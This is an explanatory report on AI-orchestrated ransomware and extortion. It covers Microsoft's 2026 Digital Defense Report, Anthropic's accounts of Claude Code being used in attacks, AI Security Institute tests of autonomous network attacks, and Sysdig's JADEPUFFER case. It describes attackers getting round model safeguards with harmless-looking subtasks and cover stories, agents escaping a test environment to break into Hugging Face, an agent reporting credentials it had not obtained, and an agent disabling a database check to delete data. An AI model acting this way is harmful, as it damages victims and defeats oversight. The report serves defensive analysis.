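# AI-Automated Ransomware in Microsoft's October 2026 Digital Defense Report

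## How ransomware attacks work, and what Microsoft reported

In a ransomware attack, criminals make an organisation's data or systems unusable and demand payment to restore them. In its annual *Digital Defense Report*, published on 1 October 2026, Microsoft (2026) claimed that AI agents, language models connected to tools, are "beginning to automate more of the attack lifecycle". But it also reported that agents still run few attacks, and that people still direct most of the complex break-ins it observes. Microsoft (2026) repeated this qualification for heads of security a month later, in *The CISO Cheat Sheet to Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2026*.

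### From floppy disks to a criminal trade

The first documented ransomware travelled on floppy disks in 1989. It stayed a curiosity until about 2016, when criminals were sending about a million emails a day infected with programs such as Locky, according to Microsoft's *Five things you need to know about ransomware*. Anyone who opened one found their files encrypted, or scrambled so that they could be read only with a secret key, and a ransom note for around $300 in Bitcoin. Victims could recover fairly easily without paying by wiping the computer and reloading their files from a backup.

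Ransoms grew when criminals turned from individuals to organisations, and grew again when they targeted those that cannot tolerate downtime, such as hospitals, schools and transport companies. In a 2024 Microsoft survey, 53% of healthcare organisations hit by ransomware paid the ransom, and the average payment was $4.4 million.

Victims with good backups can restore encrypted files, but backups don't protect against theft, so attackers now often copy the data first and threaten to publish or sell it. Some skip the encryption. Extortion covers both methods, since it means any demand for payment under threat. Sherrod DeGrippo, who runs global threat intelligence at Microsoft, uses the term "multi-extortion" for attacks that combine several threats. Microsoft reported in 2025 that extortion or ransom was the motive in more than half of the cyberattacks whose motive it knew. That figure probably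 overstates extortion's share of all attacks, because extortionists announce their motive and spies do not.

As ransom payments rose, the criminals specialised. Access brokers break into organisations and sell the access to others; Microsoft (2025), the previous year's report, called them "the hidden gatekeepers of cybercrime". Suppliers write the ransomware, and affiliates use it in attacks and hand over a share of whatever the victim pays. Some people only negotiate, and some groups run "leak sites", which publish the stolen files of victims who refuse to pay. Leaked chats from Conti, a ransomware group based in Russia, show that some members thought of themselves as ordinary software developers with an employer. The police seldom catch these criminals. More often, Microsoft's lawyers and investigators seize their domains and servers, and the criminals buy new ones.

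This trade made ransomware attacks easier for newcomers well before language models did. An affiliate could buy both the ransomware and a way into the victim's network. Post-compromise activity, which is everything an attacker does after getting in, from looking around to causing damage, was harder to buy. It can take hours or weeks, and an AI agent might do it in the attacker's place.

### One attack, stage by stage

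In a hypothetical attack, an affiliate sets out to extort a manufacturer with a few hundred staff. The outline is typical, though real attackers skip stages or change their order.

The affiliate begins with reconnaissance, finding out which of the manufacturer's systems face the internet, who works in accounts, and how much the company earns, which will determine the size of the ransom. This work requires patience, a working knowledge of networks and, if the victim is abroad, a foreign language, but no exceptional talent. It also takes time, and an affiliate who uses an evening to research one company can't use it to research others.

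The next stage is initial access, when an attacker first gets into a victim's systems. For its *State of Ransomware* survey, the security company Sophos (2026) asked 2,158 IT and security leaders how attackers had got into their organisations. Malicious email accounted for 26% of cases and phishing, in which a message tricks someone into giving up a password or similar information, for 24%. Compromised credentials accounted for 23% and software flaws for 18%, down 14 percentage points in a year. These are victims' reconstructions, and some will be wrong, but they give an idea of the skills involved. Writing a plausible email used to require fluency in the victim's language and knowledge of how an invoice or a delivery notice should look. Turning knowledge of a software flaw into a working attack, known as weaponisation, required a specialist programmer. An affiliate with neither skill could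 buy access from a broker.

Suppose the email works, and the affiliate now controls the laptop of somebody in the manufacturer's sales department. That laptop gives access to very little, so the affiliate turns to credential theft, the search for passwords and digital keys that carry more authority. Some of these credentials belong to people and others to programs, which have their own identities in Microsoft's cloud, called service principals. The skill is in knowing where systems tend to keep credentials and recognising which of fifty accounts matters.

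With better credentials, the affiliate can begin lateral movement, which means going from the first compromised system to others in the same organisation. This stage has probably depended on experience more than any other, because every company network is different and the attacker doesn't know the layout. When one route is blocked, they have to work out why and try another, all without setting off an alarm. Few people do this well, and ransomware groups value them highly.

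Exfiltration, the copying of data out of the victim's systems, is technically simpler. The labour is in searching the stolen data for the items that would do the most damage. DeGrippo's colleagues give psychological profiles as an example, and for our manufacturer it might be customer contracts or a file of staff complaints. Somebody had to read all of the data to find them, in whatever language it was written.

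A careful affiliate destroys the backups before encrypting anything, because a company that can quickly restore its files has much less reason to pay. This requires administrator rights and some familiarity with the common backup products. An attacker on the network cannot reach a copy that the company keeps offline, so DeGrippo tells companies to keep one.

Criminals automated the encryption stage first. The supplier's program encrypts the victim's data, and writing it takes skill because it must work quickly and the data must be recoverable afterward. Victims stop paying a group whose decryption keys fail. The affiliate mostly has to choose when to attack and get the program onto as many machines as possible at once.

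Then the manufacturer's staff find the ransom note. Negotiation can last days, and a good negotiator knows what the victim earns, what it fears and when it is bluffing. DeGrippo has seen criminals join the conference call where the victim was discussing the attack. Members of "The Com", a loose network of mostly young Western men, have paid a local person to throw a brick through a target's window, followed by a text message.

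Dwell time, the time between the break-in and its discovery or the final damage, has dropped from weeks to days to hours. Microsoft does not attribute that drop to AI. Because attacks were already getting faster, it is harder to measure what AI agents have added.

These stages have stayed much the same. In a post from the week of RSAC 2026, a large security conference, Microsoft (2026) argued that the barrier to sophisticated attacks had collapsed while "the techniques have not fundamentally changed". If that is right, the useful question about any case is which stages still involved a person.

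### AI agents, and how much they do

Ransomware attackers have long used automation, for example to send a million Locky emails a day. But the older tools follow a script, a list of steps that someone wrote in advance. A script can branch only where its author anticipated the need. If the manufacturer has renamed a server or changed a password, the script either stops or continues with steps that no longer work, and a person has to investigate.

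Someone gives an AI agent a goal, and the agent chooses each action based on the result of the last. The model proposes an action, the software around it carries out the action and returns the result as text, and the model proposes another. If a password fails, the agent may try a different account or leave that server alone. Because agents can adapt in this way, they could make the most difference in lateral movement, the stage where scripts do worst. But an agent can also misread a result, or make one up and carry on as though it were true.

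Attacks vary widely in how much the agent does. In an AI-assisted attack, a person directs the work and AI helps with some steps, such as polishing the phishing email, fixing broken code or summarising ten thousand stolen documents. In an AI-orchestrated attack, a person sets the goal and an agent chooses and carries out most of the steps. In both, a criminal still picks the kind of victim, pays for the servers and collects the money, so "automated ransomware" does not mean software that starts attacks on its own.

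The line between assistance and orchestration is blurry in practice. Suppose an affiliate has to approve each of the agent's proposals. This is assistance if the affiliate overrules the agent every few minutes, but orchestration if the affiliate approves everything without paying attention. Both cases look much the same in the victim's logs, so an investigator who has nothing else has to guess from the pace of the actions and any traces the model left.

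Microsoft's account of how much AI does on its own in attacks changed during 2026. In March, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage*, the company described AI mostly as an assistant that generated text, code or media while people controlled targets, objectives and deployment. In its October timeline, real-world autonomous attacks appear in July, the month of JADEPUFFER, an extortion case that the security company Sysdig documented and named. In November, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described attackers who used an AI framework to search GitHub, a code-sharing site, for applications' secret keys. Agents then used those applications to act inside the organisations that owned them.

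### The report and the data behind it

The *Digital Defense Report* is more than a hundred pages long. It covers July 2025 through June 2026 unless it states otherwise, and makes comparisons with the previous twelve months. It has an introduction followed by chapters on AI, the threat landscape, cybercrime and resilience. Terrell Cox, a deputy chief information security officer, and Mike Yeh, a deputy general counsel, signed the opening statement. Cox (2026) announced the report in *Insights from the 2026 Microsoft Digital Defense Report*. Two other executives, Tanmay Ganacharya and Wes Malaby, wrote a companion article.

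Ransomware is a small part of the report. Its section takes up three pages of the cybercrime chapter, and the word doesn't appear in any of the ten takeaways that Microsoft (2026) lists on the report's web page. Journalists gave it more prominence. Geller (2026), in *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says*, mentioned the automation of ransomware attacks in the line under the headline. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, led with speed. Microsoft's executives had encouraged this with loose phrasing. Cox and Yeh wrote that AI had compressed "the security cycle" from days to minutes, while the companion article (Microsoft, 2026) said that portions of the attack chain had gone from days to seconds. The two statements give different speeds, and neither includes a measurement.

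Most of the report's statistics describe the year that ended in June 2026. JADEPUFFER, the best-known case of automated extortion, came to light in July and so falls outside that period.

Those statistics come mainly from telemetry, the records that Microsoft's products send back to the company. Microsoft counts more than 165 trillion security signals a day. It also screens 5.2 billion emails daily and blocks about 4.7 million new malicious files. Data on this scale are very good for measuring frequencies and trends, such as which lures are spreading or how soon after a program goes live in the cloud somebody tries to break into it (the median is 5.3 hours). They reveal little about networks that run on other companies' products, and even less about whether a person or an AI agent is behind an attack, because a sign-in with a stolen password looks the same either way.

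That last weakness affects the report's main qualification, that volumes of AI-orchestrated activity remain low, because Microsoft can only count the activity it recognised as AI-orchestrated. An agent that left no telltale traces would be recorded as a human attacker. An analyst could also mistake a fast script for an agent, but a careful attacker would want to hide an agent and would have no reason to fake one. The true number is therefore likely higher than the observed one, though nobody outside the criminal groups can know by how much.

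Investigations of single incidents can establish what happened, in what order and how fast, which bulk telemetry cannot. For example, *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) followed an attacker through Microsoft's Azure cloud from reconnaissance to the deletion of resources, and linked the activity to JADEPUFFER. Such investigations cannot establish how common these attacks are, because investigators see only the victims who noticed something and called for help, or whose systems Microsoft happened to be monitoring.

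Microsoft also draws on its red team, employees who attack systems with permission to find weak points. The team believes AI creates no new class of attack but "collapses the effort needed" to find and use the existing ways in. Its tests show what is possible, but they can't show whether criminals will do it. In a laboratory test, two AI models completed a long attack on a simulated company without human help, but this too shows only what is possible, since the simulated company had no defenders.

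The remaining evidence comes from outside Microsoft, and the claim about autonomy depends on it to a surprising degree. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported the espionage campaign that begins Microsoft's timeline. Sysdig found JADEPUFFER. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own simulated network attack and got a similar result. Microsoft adds a set of AI-orchestrated intrusions from the field that share elements with JADEPUFFER. These corroborate the claim, and Microsoft has a better view of attacks than almost anyone, but they are a handful of related cases, far less evidence than the figure of 165 trillion might suggest.

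Microsoft also sells the defences it recommends. Cox's announcement appears beneath a menu of the company's security products, with links to pricing, free trials and the sales team. One of the ten takeaways is that connecting signals from email, identity, cloud and devices is among the most valuable things a defender can do, and Microsoft sells products that do this. Sophos found that email had become the most common way for attackers to get in, and advised its readers to invest in email protection, which it sells. This doesn't make the figures false, but it gives both companies a reason to choose alarming ones, so statements that don't help sales deserve a little more weight. One is the admission that AI-orchestrated attacks are still rare. Another is DeGrippo's remark that criminals do "the bare minimum to be successful", so that strong passwords, prompt updates and an offline backup are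 often enough to send them elsewhere.

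## From AI assistance to complete attacks in the laboratory, August 2025 to June 2026

In October 2025, a year before it wrote of agents automating parts of an attack, Microsoft still described AI mostly as an aid to criminals. In *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks*, the blog post that introduced the 2025 *Digital Defense Report*, it attributed at least 52% of attacks with known motives to extortion or ransomware, and said AI let criminals develop malware faster and produce more convincing phishing and other fake content.

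The 52% appears to come from Microsoft's incident responders, who investigate after a break-in. Among cases where they could tell what the attacker wanted, 33% involved extortion and 19% involved attempted destruction or human-operated ransomware. They found a ransomware payload, the program that encrypts files, in 8% of engagements. So most of the attacks counted in the 52% probably never encrypted anything, and some of the 19% may have been sabotage with no ransom demand.

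Microsoft was less consistent about what AI could do without a person. Two executives wrote in the report's opening statement that autonomous malware and AI agents "are now capable of adapting their tactics on the fly". Ten pages later, Microsoft listed malware that moves through a network without human intervention among the threats it expected to grow over the next year. The forecast fits the public cases of 2025 better, because a person still directed all the criminal ones.

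### Extortion with a coding agent

The best-documented of these cases was published in August. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and demand money for it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Programmers normally use Claude Code to write and run software on their own machines, but the criminal had it run attacks on other people's networks.

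To find targets, the agent scanned thousands of the gateways staff use to connect to their employers' networks remotely, and sorted the vulnerable ones by country and technology. (Microsoft's responders traced 12% of the breaches they investigated to exposed remote services.) During the break-ins, the agent identified important servers, extracted passwords and advised on how to gain higher privileges and move between systems. When security software detected one of the attacker's tools, the agent wrote a disguised version.

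The AI then sorted through stolen bank details, patient records and social security numbers, which an affiliate used to do by hand, and used the victims' financial data to work out how much to demand. It also wrote what Anthropic calls "profit plans", which compared the options of blackmailing the organisation, selling its data and blackmailing the individuals named in it. The ransom notes appeared when the victims' machines started up. They set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, though elsewhere Anthropic mentions demands above $500,000.

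It is harder to determine how much of the work the person did. They wrote a file of standing instructions, with preferred methods and a cover story that they were an authorised security tester. They also dropped some targets and concentrated on others. Anthropic illustrates the case with simulated examples instead of real logs. In one, the criminal supplies access details for the victims, turns off the agent's requests for confirmation and tells it to move on to the next victim when it has finished.

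Anthropic's description supports calling this attack either AI-assisted or AI-orchestrated. Anthropic credits the agent with "both tactical and strategic decisions", but describes the AI's role in the break-ins as support and guidance. By that account, a person directed the intrusions, and the agent worked more independently after the data was stolen.

The victims were real, but Anthropic could observe only what went through its own product, and it does not report whether anybody paid. Its conclusion that one operator can now have the impact of a whole criminal team is therefore based on the amount of work done, without evidence of income. The criminal encrypted nothing, so this was extortion without ransomware. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a detector for this kind of activity.

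### Ransomware that a model wrote

Anthropic's August report also describes a UK seller of ransomware that Claude had helped to write. The seller had been advertising on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The program alone cost $400, a kit with a console for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. The ransomware could encrypt files on shared drives and delete the backup copies that Windows keeps. Anthropic concluded from the help the seller needed that this person could not have built the encryption alone.

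Here AI did only the supplier's technical work. The seller handled the marketing, and any buyer still had to get into a network and spread the program through it. Anthropic identifies no victims. The effect on ransomware as a whole was probably small, because working ransomware was already easy to get, but AI let someone who couldn't program become a supplier.

The same week, the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. PromptLock contained written instructions instead of the finished code found in ordinary ransomware. It sent these instructions to an open-weight model from OpenAI, which anyone can download and run, and the model wrote new scripts on the spot to search the victim's files, copy them and encrypt them. The scripts differed from one run to the next, which made them harder to detect for antivirus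 software that looks for known patterns.

ESET had found the program on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning, and knew of no victims. There were none, because engineers at New York University had built it as a research prototype called Ransomware 3.0 and uploaded it themselves during testing. In their experiments, a complete run used about 23,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and cost roughly 70 cents. The model planned the attack and wrote the code and the ransom note. The researchers wrote the surrounding program and started it on machines they already controlled, so the experiments didn't test whether a model could break in.

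For a few days, people mistook a university experiment for the first criminal case of its kind. ESET had described the code correctly, but nobody can tell with much confidence from a sample who is behind it.

### The espionage campaign of November 2025

In November Anthropic reported a case in which the AI did much more. It said a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. The group was spying and demanded no money, but a ransomware attacker has to do most of the same things after getting in.

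Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a different Chinese operation, in which a group spent nine months attacking Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. That group used Claude for advice and programming in 12 of the 14 categories of a standard catalogue of attack techniques. In the November case, which was AI-orchestrated by the definitions used here, the agent carried out the attack itself. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. For instance, they approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in and the use of stolen credentials, and decided which data to take.

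The attackers got around Claude's safeguards by dividing the work into small tasks that each looked harmless, and by telling the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security company. The August extortionist had made nearly the same claim.

The agent sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. Anthropic regarded these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An affiliate with an unreliable agent would have the same problem, although a false claim about one victim matters less when there are plenty of others.

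Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as file fingerprints, that other companies needed to look for the same attackers and confirm the account. They also pointed out that the tools were mostly ordinary open-source ones and that few of the intrusions succeeded. Some doubted that attackers could get a model to comply so readily when it often refused similar requests from legitimate security staff.

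The 80 to 90% figure also depends on what is counted. An agent that scans a network performs thousands of small actions, while a person who approves the break-in performs one, so the AI's share of the actions would be huge even if people had made every important decision. Later accounts have tended to round the figure up. The consultancy Booz Allen, in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), described the campaign as "conducted almost entirely by AI". The campaign seems likely to have happened, since Anthropic had little to gain from inventing an abuse of its own product, but the exact division of labour is much less certain.

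### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

Laboratory tests can show what an AI model did on its own, because the people running them know that nobody helped it. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The model starts with access to the network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), it must then steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. They include reconnaissance, credential theft, lateral movement and reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

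Each model worked in the loop of action and result described earlier, with standard security-testing tools and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Older models had never completed the whole attack. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's new model had done so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best.

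OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks, completing 2 of 10 attempts in the institute's test, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 out of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 out of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer Mythos also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network with industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version never completed it, getting stuck in the office part of the network before it reached the industrial equipment.

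Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. With 3 successes in 10, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and with 2, from about 3% to 56% (95% confidence intervals). The difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5 in April might have been luck, but luck does not explain how models from two companies did something no model had done before.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos, because GPT-5.5 did about as well in a range of cyber tests, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). That is a reasonable objection to treating Mythos as unique, but it is not reassuring, since it means that more than one company could build such a model.

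The institute's shorter tests show a similar trend. They measure a model's "time horizon", which is how long an expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. The 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes under a tight token limit. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. The size of that margin is hard to estimate because the suite contains only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time.

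The institute published no price for a Mythos attempt, but in July it put a full 100-million-token run at about $85 for either Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. At that price, Mythos's three successes in ten attempts would have cost just under $300 each. Mythos may have cost several times as much, but a completed attack would still have cost far less than the August extortionist's lowest demand of $75,000.

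### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic could ban the extortionist's accounts because Claude runs on computers that Anthropic controls or supervises. A criminal can run an open-weight model privately, with no account to ban, and can often train away its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Defenders therefore have a practical interest in how soon open-weight models catch up with models like Claude.

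In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between open-weight and frontier models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months during most of 2025. The seven-month figure comes from the 32-step attack, where GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. On short, self-contained tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models only four months older. The institute put more trust in the short tasks because it had many more of them. But the 32-step attack involves lateral movement through an unfamiliar network, which is closer to what a ransomware affiliate needs, so the seven-month figure may be more relevant.

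It went out of date later that month, when the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3. The model's Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records one completed attack in ten attempts. By then four closed models had completed the attack, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

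| Model | Weights | Complete attacks | Average progress (of 32 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | None | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, April version | Closed | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Closed | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | None reported | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 1 of 10 | 17 |

How far open-weight models lagged depends on the measure. If one success is enough, they were little more than three months behind, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. By average progress, the lag was five months, since Kimi K3 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Kimi K3 was still much less reliable than the April version of Mythos.

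Kimi K3 was weaker at weaponisation. UK AISI and CAISI gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and counted how often they could turn one into full control over what the program does. Kimi K3 never succeeded, while the leading closed models succeeded with 20 of the 41 on average. A criminal with Kimi K3 would have done better to buy access from a broker or use an attack someone else had already written.

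Price is a smaller obstacle. The institute estimated that a full run of the 32-step test would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, at advertised rates. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get very far through the test. It occasionally refused a task but complied when the testers asked again. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

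Some criminals will not wait for open-weight models. The August extortionist used a leading closed model, giving it a cover story. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the falling cost of attacks to freely available hacking frameworks, used with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. For a criminal who can find such a reseller or persuade a model to help, the lag may be close to zero.

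### From a test network to a real victim

The 32-step attack begins where an access broker's service ends, and most of it is the post-compromise work that affiliates couldn't easily buy. The test is therefore more relevant to criminal ransomware than, for example, a test of phishing emails or of a model's ability to write an encryption program.

A failed attack also does little harm to a ransomware criminal, who can move on to another company. If the laboratory success rate of 30% holds outside the laboratory, an affiliate who attacks ten companies can expect to succeed against three. The same rate would worry a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry and may have only one chance.

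The result probably wouldn't hold everywhere, because the test network had no defenders or security software and the model wasn't penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded only that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it access. That description probably fits many ransomware victims, but far from all of them. Microsoft reports that when criminals attacked a global shipping company in February 2025, the defences disrupted the attack 14 minutes after first observing it and stopped the encryption 68 seconds after it began. An agent that takes hours to cross a network and repeatedly sets off alarms on the way would give defences like those many chances to stop it.

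"The Last Ones" also had a planted route from start to finish, which a real company's network may not have. In June, the leading systems had more modest results on another set of simulated networks, *AgentCyberRange* (2026). They completed a fair part of the attacks but were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers".

By December, the objection that the route through the network had been planted was weaker. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a harder network with stronger security controls and no deliberate way through. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the two newer models succeeded in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) counts 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. Though the sample is small, 12 successes out of 12 implies a success rate of at least about 74%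 under those conditions. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, but also that a set-up error had given the model a head start.

There was still no security team watching, and the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The missing security team matters more than the disabled safeguards, because the criminals of 2025 got past such safeguards and open-weight models have soon followed closed ones. As of December 2026, the institute has published no comparable result against people who are trying to stop the attack.

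The 32-step test also leaves out some of the criminal's work. It ends with stolen data, which is enough for extortion but not for ransomware. The model didn't have to find a victim, destroy backups, negotiate or collect the money. Claude had already drafted ransom notes and set ransom amounts in the August case, so models can clearly do some of this work, but nobody had tested the whole sequence from choosing a company to getting paid.

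In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Booz Allen treats the incident as proof that a model can carry out a complete attack on a real network. It is strong evidence that such abilities are not limited to simulations, although the agents were running at a leading AI laboratory and did not demand a ransom. JADEPUFFER, which did involve extortion, came to light the same month.

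## The JADEPUFFER case, July 2026

Microsoft's example of automated ransomware comes from Sysdig, which sells cloud security software. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), published on 1 July 2026 by Michael Clark, who directs Sysdig's threat research, described an extortion attack that the company had watched and called it the "first documented case of agentic ransomware". Sysdig gave the name JADEPUFFER to the operator, meaning whoever ran the AI agent, but people soon used it for the agent as well.

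### From a Langflow server to a production database

The agent got in through Langflow, free software for building applications with language models. Older versions have a flaw that lets anyone on the internet run code on the server without logging in. The flaw scores 9.8 on a ten-point severity scale, according to The Hacker News (2026), and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed it since May 2025 as one attackers were using. Updating Langflow fixes it. Criminals target Langflow servers because companies often set them up in a hurry and leave the keys to AI services and cloud accounts on them.

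Once inside, the agent looked at what was running on the machine and searched for keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini, credentials for American and Chinese cloud providers, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It copied Langflow's database, read the copy and then deleted it. It found a storage service on the internal network that still had its default password, and took a file of credentials from it. It also set the server to contact the attacker every 30 minutes, which would preserve its access.

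The agent's real target was a production server (one a business depends on) belonging to someone else. It ran a MySQL database and Nacos, an Alibaba program that stores the settings other programs need to run and find each other. The agent logged in to the database as root, the account with full authority. It then attacked Nacos in several ways at once, using weaknesses that had been public for about five years, and created an administrator account for itself. For about eight minutes it tested whether it could get from the database into the machine running it. Then it cleaned up and left a marker recording that it had done so.

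The agent then encrypted all 1,342 configuration items in Nacos and deleted the originals along with their change history. It left the ransom note as a new table in the database, and two minutes later rewrote the note to include the exact number of items. Finally, it deleted whole databases. When MySQL blocked one deletion because other data depended on that database, the agent turned off the dependency check, deleted the database and turned the check back on. Crystal Morin, a strategist at Sysdig, estimated in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) that the attack on the production database took about 30 minutes.

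Clark acknowledges that none of the techniques was new or sophisticated. The case matters only if a language model chose and combined them, so its importance depends almost entirely on Sysdig's evidence that one did.

### Did a model choose the steps?

Two other explanations are plausible. The attacker may have run a prepared script. Criminals have long used scripts to extort the owners of exposed databases, sometimes thousands of them, by deleting the data and leaving a note in a new table. Clark found that the table name and contact address in this note didn't match any known campaign of that kind, but the damage looked much the same. Alternatively, a person may have used a coding assistant, copying the model's code to the server and the server's errors back to the model.

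Sysdig gives four lines of evidence that the attacker was an agent. The most visible is the commentary in the attacker's code. Short programs meant to run once contained explanations of what each step was for and why some databases were "high-ROI" (high return on investment). People rarely annotate throwaway code, while language models do it by default. But this shows only that a model wrote the code. A person could have used a coding assistant and sent its comments to the server without reading them, or had a model write the entire script a week earlier. In one comment, though, the agent noted that a particular database was the largest and decided to delete it too, which suggests that it wrote the code after looking at the server rather than in advance.

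The evidence journalists quoted most was a 31-second repair. The agent tried to log in to Nacos with its new administrator account and failed. Twelve seconds later it tried the default login and prepared a simpler password. After another 19 seconds it sent 15 lines of code that deleted the account and rebuilt it by a different method. The login worked 11 seconds later. Clark thinks the original method had stored a blank password because a component was missing.

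Clark calls this an accurate diagnosis, but it looks more like fast, sensible trial and error, since the agent's first attempted repair reused the same faulty method. Still, a script would have trouble doing this. Its author might well include a fallback for a failed login, but would be unlikely to also anticipate a storage service that answered in an unexpected format, a changed signing key and a database that rejected a deletion. This attacker met all of these problems, and each time its next program dealt with the specific one it had met.

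The 31 seconds are less useful for ruling out a person. Morin argued that nobody could understand the fault and type 15 lines of code in that time. That is true of somebody working alone, but a person using a coding assistant doesn't have to type the code. A quick person copying text between two windows might just manage it once. If the assistant can run its own code after asking for confirmation, the person only has to press a key.

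The number of payloads, meaning programs sent to the server, is better evidence against copying by hand. Clark counted more than 600 distinct payloads and later said 600 to 800. Clark gives no total duration for either figure and mentions sessions weeks apart, so we can't calculate a rate for the whole attack. But even if only 100 of the payloads were sent during the half-hour spent on the production database, that would be one every 18 seconds. Few people would keep up that pace, and it's hard to see why they would want to when agents that can do it are easy to get.

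Sysdig also planted text for the attacker to find. Clark said very little about this in the July post but explained the method on the podcast. Sysdig hides the location of a file or page in ordinary paragraphs, encodes them and sometimes writes them in rare languages. No fixed pattern marks the location, so a script can't extract it. If the attacker promptly goes there, something has decoded and understood the text. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) had combined a similar trick with measurements of response time on servers they set up to attract attackers. They recorded 8.1 million hacking attempts and eight possible AI agents in about three months.

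This is Sysdig's best evidence that the attack was not scripted. A person could also decode and translate the paragraph, or paste it into a chatbot and follow the answer, but would take longer. Knowing the response time would therefore help a great deal in ruling out a person, but Clark's post gives neither the response time nor the planted text. Readers have to trust Sysdig's claim that the attacker's reaction made sense only as a response to that text.

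The fourth item is the Bitcoin address in the ransom note, which is a standard example from Bitcoin's developer documentation. It appears many times in language models' training data, so the agent may have reproduced it as a placeholder. But the address also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and whose owner moves every deposit out at once. Clark could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or the operator controlled the wallet. Even if it was a mistake, a careless person could have made it by leaving a model's placeholder in the note, so the address adds almost nothing to the case for autonomy.

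Together, the evidence makes a fixed script very unlikely and copying by hand unlikely. It doesn't rule out an operator who watched the agent work and occasionally approved or redirected a step. The operator probably let the agent work mostly on its own, in which case the attack still counts as AI-orchestrated.

Sysdig's 31 seconds would be easier to judge if there were human activity from the same attack to compare them with, but Sysdig has none. In November, Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* described a ransomware attack that does allow this comparison. Some parts of the attack showed a person at the keyboard, and others showed an agent working in a loop. Baciu wrote it for the security company Bitdefender, which had never investigated a case like it before.

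### The entry server was probably a decoy

The Langflow server was almost certainly a honeypot, or decoy, although Sysdig's posts describe it as a compromised machine and never call it a decoy. Clark said on the podcast that Sysdig had been able to "seed that system" with hidden text. In the July post, Clark writes that the agent saved a stolen file "inside the jail", which normally means a sealed environment where an intruder can do no harm, and that Sysdig logged the file as a captured artifact. The server also still had the unrepaired flaw when the attacker returned after the post came out. A company that had just read about its own break-in would presumably have updated Langflow or turned the server off.

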